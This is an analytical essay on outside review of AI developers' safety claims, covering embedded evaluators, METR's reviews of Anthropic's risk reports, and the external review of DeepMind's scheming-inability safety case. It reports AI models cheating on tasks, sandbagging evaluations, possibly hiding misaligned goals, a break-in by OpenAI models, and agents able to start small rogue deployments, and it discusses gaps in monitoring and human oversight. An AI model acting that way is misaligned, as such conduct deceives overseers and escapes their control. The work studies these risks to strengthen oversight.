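In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of access through the API. An evaluator with only this kind of access can't learn whether the company's monitor covers every place where the model works, or what staff do when the monitor raises an alarm.

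Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished version of OpenAI's models could not have caught their break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened well before the models were finished. A model may also do its worst damage inside the company, months before any customer can use it. Apollo Research therefore wants *embedded evaluators*, outside staff who work within the company with about the same access as an employee.

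This seems right for claims about control measures, since an embedded reviewer at the coding-agent company could find the overnight jobs even if the company had missed them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers start with three areas: how they monitor the agents they use internally, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and how well aligned the models are. A control claim depends mostly on the first two. The paper also recommends continuous assessment, a detailed public report at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent problems.

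An outside reviewer working inside a company may still not see everything. METR spent August to October examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa, METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

### Levels of assurance

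Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which depend partly on the access auditors have. At the lower levels, auditors can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system, while at the higher levels they examine the organisation as a whole.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
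| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, and wider coverage of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's autumn work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 if judged by access alone. But it concerned one question, and Anthropic had collected much of the data used as evidence. An AAL-2 audit should also let the auditors decide how to measure things. Brundage and colleagues want this at every level, because an auditor who only confirms a company's own measurements will miss whatever the company forgot to measure.

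The levels would help a customer understand what an independent review involved. "Independently reviewed" alone could mean anything from an afternoon's reading to a month at the company's offices, but a customer who saw "reviewed at AAL-1" would at least know that the reviewer relied mostly on what the company supplied.

### The terms METR worked under in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators and named METR as an example. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The company wanted outsiders to see the sensitive material it couldn't publish, and to publish their own reasoning and conclusions about the risks.

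EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provides desks and equipment for a METR team of six. According to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

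Anthropic also gave up any veto over what METR publishes. Anthropic can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, without revealing the redacted information.

METR's right to tell readers whether a finding depends on redacted text comes from its own approach to risk assessments, which it had published the day before.

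These are better terms than METR had for the reviews it published around the same time:

| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5, September 22 | Ten business days of access to the model, among other evidence | Review and edit METR's summary | METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto publication, or redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes after feedback |
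| Assessment of research speed, November 5 | Internal data, the private risk report and interviews | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they started under older terms and expected future work to have different terms. They call their review relatively lightweight and say none of their conclusions changed before publication.

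A reviewer who has seen more secrets has more to redact. Nothing was redacted from the METR review that Anthropic could have blocked entirely, while a great deal was redacted from the one for which METR had much deeper access. A developer can therefore offer generous publishing terms at little risk if it shows the reviewer very little.

A developer that can veto publication can make its record look better than it is, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose reviewers write ten reports on a developer, four of them critical, and the developer blocks three of the critical ones. The public sees seven reports, only one of them critical. Without a list of the reviews that were started, a reader can't tell this developer from one that was reviewed seven times and earned six good reports. Even an unused veto can matter, because a reviewer may tone down a report to get it past the developer,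 even if nobody mentions the veto. Giving up the veto, as Anthropic did in October, removes both problems, at least for work under the new terms.

Some comment from the developer is still useful because reviewers make factual mistakes. METR (2026) handled this well in May by publishing both its original review of Anthropic's section on automated research and an updated one. Each included an appendix on how the two differed, and METR advised readers to use the original.

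Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12.

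### A verdict without its evidence

The largest test of these arrangements so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their contents.

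A reader can still infer a fair amount. According to Brinsa, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, so the verdict was not negotiated. The reader also knows which parts of the argument depend on missing evidence. Anthropic let METR publish a less reassuring estimate of the speed-up than the company's public statement in August.

Readers can't check METR's judgement, which mattered a lot in this case. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team wasn't unanimous. Another group of honest, skilled people could have read the same files and reached a different conclusion. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

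The harm from a redaction therefore depends on what kind of evidence it hides. When the coding-agent company withholds the names of the systems the overnight jobs use, a reviewer can confirm that the systems are what the company says they are, and any other reviewer would confirm the same thing. If the company withheld 50 ambiguous transcripts that one reviewer thought harmless, a reader would have much less reason to accept that reviewer's view.

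Arithmetic like that for the developer's own statement shows how doubts about the reviewer come in. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that the company's measures are adequate. Any reviewer approves adequate measures 90% of the time. An independent reviewer also approves 20% of inadequate ones, but a captured reviewer, who favours the company, approves 90% of them. (These figures are invented.)

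| How likely the reader thinks it is that the reviewer is independent | Belief in adequacy after approval | Belief in adequacy after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 11% |
| 50% | 62% | 18% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

A reader who is unsure whether a reviewer is independent should give its approval little weight but accept its criticism almost fully, because a reviewer under the developer's influence would seldom criticise. In May, METR said that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and even a reader who suspected METR of being too close to Anthropic had good reason to believe this. That reader could reasonably give little weight to METR's agreement that the risk was very low.

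Publishing the evidence lets other experts check the reasoning, so the reader's opinion of the reviewer matters less. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for this. She thinks outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Open evidence also makes it easier to tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. She admits that full openness isn't possible. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident came with an appendix on its methods, but METR didn't share its prompts or code.

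Anthropic's reason for the November redactions also wouldn't apply to all information. Details of how a company trains models faster could help a competitor do the same, but knowing what share of an agent's tasks a monitor covers, or how often staff answer an alarm within an hour, would mostly help competitors be safer. A developer that wanted to hide those figures would need another reason, and security would seldom be a good one because summary numbers rarely reveal enough to help an attacker.

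### The case against METR

The sharpest criticism came before most of these terms were public. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No" to the question in its title.

The most serious objection in the essay concerns personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under this standard. The ties of senior staff also matter, because senior staff control the careers of the people doing the review.

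Independence also depends on funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, their main product, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. METR also has an indirect connection to Anthropic through the foundation Coefficient Giving, which supported the organisation METR split off from. The foundation's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there and is married to the company's president. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but points out that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving paid for.

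METR also has only about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands, and Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of those 35 evaluate models. Finally, METR has no power that Anthropic can't take back. A company can ask METR to leave, which it couldn't do with a government inspector, and METR's staff know this. Gyges would have preferred a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable rights beyond publication.

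This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on anybody at METR being dishonest. Gyges praises METR's professionalism and candour. The Gujarat trial supports the argument, since the arrangement there also changed what people reported.

### How METR and Anthropic answer

METR's published policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers judge how much to discount a favourable verdict, but it doesn't make the verdict more accurate.

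METR's record is better evidence of its independence. Its May review found significant problems with the rigour of Anthropic's argument and caught the company counting a missing survey response as a "no". In November, METR also wrote that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds by July. A reviewer afraid of losing access would probably have kept quiet. These examples don't prove that METR is equally frank about everything, and a friendly reviewer might find it easier to criticise an argument than to say that a launch was unsafe. METR hasn't yet had to say that about Anthropic, so nobody knows how doing so would affect the relationship.

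Anthropic's answer is partly that it wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, and few people outside the AI companies do. Evaluators and AI companies draw their staff from the same small community, so some friendships are hard to avoid. Anthropic also lists independence as a requirement, which includes holding no equity in the company. This rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest but not the social ties that worry Gyges most. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds could help more. People at Accenture or SecureBio may share fewer friends with Anthropic's staff, though Accenture has commercial interests of its own.

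The staffing figures mostly support Gyges. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for just over eleven weeks, and included around fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a year of one person's work on a single question. Six embedded people can do several such investigations a year, but that isn't enough to watch a company of thousands, so a reader shouldn't take their silence about some part of it as approval.

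Whether this defeats the arrangement depends on its purpose. It looks inadequate as a substitute for regulation, and Gyges is right to object to anyone presenting it as one. But a small team with good access can do a lot to check whether particular claims in a risk report are true. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building the work around trying to confirm or refute a developer's safety claims. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

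### Bank examiners and accountants

Amodei and Anthropic both compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Accountants who audit company accounts are the other obvious comparison. The American versions differ from METR's position in several ways:

| | Bank examiner | Auditor of a listed company | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The government | A committee of the company's board | Anthropic |
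| Who pays | Often the banks, through compulsory fees | The company | Donors, with free tokens from Anthropic |
| Access to information | By law | By agreement, and officers may not mislead the auditor | By agreement |
| What the public sees | Very little | A short formal opinion | A report, with redactions |
| Who can end the work | The government | The company or the auditor | Anthropic or METR |

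An outside check can be independent even when the company under review pays for it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, gets most of its budget from fees on those banks. The fees are compulsory and a bank can't choose its examiner, which is similar to what the economists arranged in Gujarat. Problems arose when banks could choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being lenient and depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis.

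Legal power isn't enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had found problems but hadn't acted forcefully enough. The public didn't know about the warnings because bank supervisors keep their findings secret. METR's reports are more open than that, even with redactions.

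Financial auditors are closer to METR's position, but worse off in one respect because their clients pay them. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other work auditors could do for their clients, made a committee of the client's board responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a body to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Without one, the only people checking METR are volunteers like Gyges, who can see only what METR and Anthropic publish.

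The coding-agent company could adopt some of this without waiting for a law, and it would lose very little if it is confident in its monitor. It could let its largest customers choose the reviewer. It could also pay the full fee before the work starts, agree in writing on what it may redact, and hire a second firm to repeat a random tenth of the tests.

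## What outside reviewers found in developers' safety arguments

A few outside teams have examined an AI developer's safety argument in detail and published what they found. Six specialists spent three months on one safety case from Google DeepMind. METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 and has also assessed four companies side by side. The reviewers mostly accepted or did not challenge the developers' conclusions, but they found the supporting arguments much weaker than they had appeared.

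### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. This is an inability claim, so they didn't have to show that the model's aims were good.

Their argument has two branches:

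1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, meaning some knowledge of what it is, where it is running and how people oversee it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

The conclusion follows if both branches of the argument are true. DeepMind supported the first with published research and its own analysis of possible threats, and the second with the model's poor results on test tasks.

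The second branch is fairly easy to satisfy, because the model only has to lack one of the two abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the two are independent, the reader can be 96% confident that it lacks at least one. But a model could fail both sets of tests on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Thinking to do this requires some situational awareness, so the tests are most likely to be wrong about a dangerous model, one that has both abilities.

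The first branch has no such backup. If a model could do severe harm without exceptional stealth, the stealth tests would no longer matter and the reader's 96% would fall to 80%. If it didn't need situational awareness either, the case would have no support left.

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case, or roughly four months of one person's work in total. They published the result in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from public documents. They followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was unsafe.

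### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers first looked for cases where someone had caused severe harm without hiding anything, and found two clear ones. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, privileged access and a failure of the ordinary checks were enough to cause the harm.

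These examples are evidence against an assumption in the first branch of DeepMind's argument, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from this that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm.

DeepMind's safety case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, so someone defending DeepMind could reply that only CrowdStrike is a proper counterexample. They could also point out that both incidents were accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to get a change it knew to be harmful past its reviewers.

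The second reply is better, but it doesn't establish the premise. If an honest mistake of that size can go undetected, a deliberate one might too, and it is hard to see why a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to manage it. The examples don't show how much stealth a model would need, and DeepMind's argument required a definite answer.

DeepMind had labelled its evidence for the premise "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found a short paragraph stating that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company, which they considered an intuitive analogy rather than threat modelling or examples. For the claim about situational awareness, DeepMind cited two papers as expert consensus. The reviewers thought these showed at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that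 "basic" awareness was the right threshold.

### What the tests could support

For both stealth and situational awareness, the reviewers rated the test results "moderate" as evidence about the test tasks and "weak" as evidence about deployment. The awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests overlapped, so they provided less separate evidence than their number suggested. Because there is only weak evidence that the agent lacks each ability, the invented figure of 80% looks too high.

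They then wrote three countercases against using the safety case to justify a deployment:

- **The tests can't carry the claim.** They record behaviour on particular tasks, while DeepMind was claiming that an ability was absent. DeepMind hadn't shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. It also hadn't made clear whether the system under test was the bare model or the model with the tools and memory it might have at work.
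- **The case relies on human oversight without describing it.** An AI system works faster than an employee and can produce more than anyone has time to read, and many copies of it may make the same mistake at once. The people overseeing it get tired of alarms, run short of time, and tend to trust the machine.
- **The case is only about the product.** Regulators of aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and medical devices don't accept product tests alone. They also want evidence about how the company builds and checks its products.

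The second countercase is the most important for anyone interested in control measures. DeepMind's safety case contained a control claim that DeepMind hadn't supported, though the argument looked like a pure inability claim, the sort that needs no safeguards. The model needed great stealth to do damage only because people were supposed to be watching it. With poor oversight, a clumsy schemer could do as much damage as a skilled one.

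Several basic facts were also missing. DeepMind wrote that its case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Search and Gmail. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case covered harm from honest mistakes, or whether it covered harm from a human misusing a scheming model. DeepMind itself listed several defeaters and still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it didn't estimate the remaining risk, explain why that risk was acceptable, or state how confident it was in the top-level claim. The reviewers roughly assessed criticality themselves and rated it high, because the harm could be severe, exposure might be very broad, and nobody knew how controllable the system would be.

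### How much the review of DeepMind proves

The reviewers also praised the case for its clear top-level claim and thoughtful tests, and commended DeepMind for making the tests public. They found the case more open about its structure and weak points than most of what developers publish. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

Some of the reviewers' criticism may be unfair. They acknowledged that they judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, but couldn't find out whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it only as exploratory research. A research paper doesn't need a full hazard analysis. The review also had only one round, so DeepMind had little opportunity to answer objections that a few emails might have settled. Some of the six had never worked on safety cases before. The reviewers wrote that with closer contact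 they might have rejected the case very early and asked for the missing documents before spending more time on it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro very probably couldn't have caused a catastrophe by scheming, and the review doesn't conclude that it could have. Much more capable models have since replaced it. Readers who believed DeepMind's conclusion in 2025 were probably right to, but the published argument supported that conclusion less strongly than it appeared to.

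### METR's three grades

METR's work on Anthropic began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the company wrote as practice for obligations it expected to have later. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) agreed with this conclusion. It had asked for evidence beyond the drafts, which led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and its own review.

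The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic went through eight ways in which a model's sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as spoiling safety research, hiding weaknesses in code to help a later model, or influencing decisions inside a major government. When METR reviewed it in March 2026, it graded each of the main claims on three separate scales:

- *Analytical rigour*: does the reasoning support the claim, and is the report realistic about how strong the evidence is?
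- *Adequacy of information*: does Anthropic explain the evidence clearly, or would sharing a little more remove some ambiguity?
- *Agreement*: does METR think that evidence supports the claim, whether the evidence is in the report or comes from somewhere else?

METR could find the reasoning weak and still agree with the report's main conclusion because it found no "critical" issues, meaning ones that would have made it disagree. A "significant" issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the main conclusion.

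| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, the risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| Training of this kind is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
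| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| The model's limited abilities, together with the safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR's "uncertain" rating on hidden goals weakens the finding in the row above it. METR agreed that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but if the model could have hidden them, that result is only weak evidence that it has none. METR also marked down three of the eight sabotage pathways because Anthropic's argument about them relied on the same assessment.

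METR had several reasons for this doubt. It expected the model to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how this affected its behaviour. METR had also seen misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught. On its own software tasks, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it used different infrastructure and checks for the two models.

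The evidence about the model's abilities was even thinner. It came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. According to the report, none of them believed that the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But at first, three had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR didn't know how the follow-up had gone, but worried that it had pressured people to change their minds.

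In the private exchanges, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse at it than reported. This was good news about the model, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

METR recommended extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% coverage to closer to 100%. By comparison, a hypothetical company that leaves 8% of its agent's tasks unmonitored has fairly good coverage.

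METR's review improved Anthropic's report. METR read one version in February and another in March, and dropped two significant issues and six minor ones because of changes Anthropic made in between.

A reader who read only METR's overall "agree" would have missed nearly all of this, as well as how much METR relied on the model's uneventful first weeks of public use.

### A conclusion that later evidence rescued

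METR's May review covered another part of Anthropic's February reporting, the claim that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR thought the report didn't adequately support this claim, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

METR changed its mind because of evidence from after the model's release. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. There was therefore a decent case by May that the risk was very low, but a careful reader who had only the report when Anthropic made that claim in February should have doubted it.

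METR objected mostly to another internal survey, saying that Anthropic had asked too few people, offered answer options that were too coarse, and framed the survey poorly. METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also raised another objection that turned out to be important. Anthropic had argued about *full* automation, but METR pointed out that AI might greatly speed up AI research long before that, which could be dangerous too.

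### The core argument of the August report

Anthropic's August 2026 report has a more elaborate argument about misalignment, mainly concerning Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It divides misalignment by whether the company knows about it and how widely it appears. *Pervasive* misalignment affects a model's behaviour generally, and *context-dependent* misalignment appears only in certain circumstances. Anthropic makes eight claims:

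| | Claim | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Covers problems the company has found |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Trust |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Covers problems that tests may miss |
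| 5 | The measures are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Control |
| 6 | They are somewhat likely to prevent it from unknown pervasive misalignment | Control, in the hardest case |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Answers the doubt that the list of threats is incomplete |
| 8 | The risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose is low | Covers deliberate tampering |

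Separate claims are a clear improvement on a general assurance that the models are safe, because a reviewer can challenge one claim at a time and see which others would be weakened. The seventh claim, that the list of threats is good enough, is especially welcome because arguments that rely on such a list often omit it.

Anthropic offers four reasons for Claim 3. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately bad training processes, "somewhat unlikely" based on an examination of how it trained these particular models, and "unlikely" based on the alignment assessment. Anthropic concludes from the four together that it is "very unlikely".

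Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness, and the first and last probably do. Anthropic knows that its earlier models were free of severe misalignment partly because it assessed them, presumably by similar methods. If a model can fool those methods, both the current result and the earlier models' good record are unreliable.

The parts of Claim 5 also differ in strength. Anthropic treats threats inside the company separately from those in outside use, and reversible threats separately from irreversible ones. It argues that catastrophe is less likely in outside use than in internal use, but only "somewhat likely" to be prevented if a threat arises there. That seems sensible, since Anthropic can't watch a customer's systems as closely as its own. But a company building a coding agent on a Claude model therefore gets one of the weaker assurances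 in the report.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, two of the four ratings got worse, including misalignment, which went from "very low" to "low".

### Why METR agreed in October

Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's reply on October 20. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

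Of the eight claims, METR relied on something like Claim 1 and gave little weight to Claims 3, 5 and 6. "Limited" is also relative. Mythos 5 had gone far enough beyond a hacking exercise in July to affect real organisations, and a model can evidently do that and still lack what it would need to carry out a long covert plan that ends in catastrophe.

METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's method would detect a higher risk if there were one. This may be the most damaging point in the review, because a "low" rating provides little evidence of low risk if the method would produce the same rating when the risk was higher.

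METR saw Anthropic material that included examples missing from the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In October, outside reviewers also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI responded to the findings.

METR's agreement is therefore easy to misuse. Suppose the coding-agent company builds its product on a Claude model and writes on its website that independent experts agree the risk is low, so customers can rely on the safeguards. The claim about expert agreement would be roughly true, at least for the models and kinds of harm METR considered, but it wouldn't show that customers can rely on the safeguards, because METR agreed in spite of its opinion of them.

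### "Less than two" and "roughly two"

On November 5, METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research, along with its own investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, even though those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR could compare the report's public statement, that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research, with the less certain private version. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

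The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and "less than two" wasn't false as a best estimate. But someone who read only the public version would have been more confident than the company was. A reviewer needed private access to discover this, because the public text alone didn't reveal it. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had no opportunity to make such a comparison.

METR's own estimate was close to Anthropic's private one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate as showing that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. By November, METR therefore had evidence of the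 kind of large speed-up, short of full automation, that it had criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking.

Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by the result, because people at the AI companies had been saying much the same in public. But he reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is mildly reassuring about METR, because reviewers who find something they didn't expect are less likely to have been looking to confirm what they already believed.

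Mowshowitz regrets that the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would have helped outsiders judge whether the speed-up is likely to continue.

### Reviewing companies instead of single models

A review of one company's report follows the questions that company chose. METR tried a different approach in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed the risk of *rogue deployment*, in which AI agents run without the developer's knowledge or permission. It covered agents that the four companies were using internally between February 16 and March 16.

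This suits claims about control measures better than a test of each model at release does. A company's permissions, monitoring and staff habits apply to all the agents it uses, including models it hasn't released and may never release.

URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarises a report in which METR found that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make one that would be very hard to shut down. METR had 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour to draw on.

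That is a more worrying description than "very low but not negligible", METR's verdict on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 at about the same time. The two are compatible, because an agent might well manage to start something without permission and still have almost no chance of turning it into a catastrophe before somebody stopped it. A reviewer's conclusion depends heavily on what they are asked to rate. A customer deciding how closely to watch an agent would probably learn more from the finding about small rogue deployments, since an agent can do a lot of damage to one company without causing a catastrophe.

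The pilot was significantly limited because, according to URIBurner, METR explicitly left out *indirect undermining*, in which AI weakens human control without starting a rogue deployment. The DeepMind reviewers had described similar "precursor" pathways, in which a model now in use weakens the company's defences, either on purpose or because staff come to rely on it too much, and a later model takes advantage. This can happen without any agent doing anything dramatic, so a list of incidents might not reveal it.

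In a June document, METR (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and by how deceptive it was. These ratings are more useful than a count alone, because 44 minor oversteps would mean something quite different from 44 attempts to deceive. The document also lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the things METR considers. In May, METR had used the absence of any reports that Opus 4.6 was automating research as evidence. Such evidence is legitimate, but its strength depends on how likely someone would have been to notice and report the behavior.

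### Agreement for other reasons

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in March, May and October, but largely for reasons other than Anthropic's main ones. In March it pointed to weeks of uneventful public use, in May to its own later tests, and in October to the limits of what the models could do. Anthropic had also cited the models' limited abilities, but alongside many arguments about training, assessment and safeguards that METR found much less convincing.

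A reviewer who reaches the developer's conclusion from separate evidence gives a second argument for it. If the reviewer only checked and approved the developer's reasoning, any error in that reasoning would make both of them wrong. A reader of METR's May review could reasonably be more confident that Opus 4.6 wasn't about to automate research than if METR had only found nothing wrong with Anthropic's survey.

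But the second line supports only the conclusion, not the steps the developer took to reach it. Suppose a reviewer agrees that the coding agent is unlikely to cause serious harm because it isn't skilled enough to do much damage. The reader should become more confident in the top-level claim, but hasn't learned whether the monitor flags misconduct or whether staff respond in time. If the reviewer looked at the monitor and wasn't impressed, the reader should be less confident in it than before.

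Anthropic's conclusions have held up in METR's judgement so far, but that is weak evidence about the developer's next report. Being right while the risk is low doesn't show that a method would detect a rise in risk, and in October METR doubted that Anthropic's would. METR believed that every model reviewed so far posed little risk of catastrophe, so nobody has yet seen how Anthropic's method, or METR's, performs when the risk is high.

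Some people will think METR too generous, because a reviewer who finds the argument in a safety report inadequate could refuse to endorse the conclusion and leave the developer to produce a better argument. The DeepMind reviewers came close to this when they found so many unresolved doubts that they didn't try to assess confidence. Their approach puts more pressure on the developer and suits a regulator who has to decide whether a case is good enough. METR's is more useful to somebody who has to act now and wants to know how dangerous the models probably are. Cotra would go further in METR's direction and have outside investigators produce new evidence about the risk instead of trying to prove or disprove companies' claims.

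Separate grades give readers both kinds of answer, provided that people quote all of them. In its May review, METR also stated plainly what it would have concluded from the developer's evidence alone, which is even more useful. Any reviewer could easily include such a statement, and it would stop a developer from presenting agreement with its conclusion as approval of its argument.

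## When a safety claim expires or is carried to another deployment

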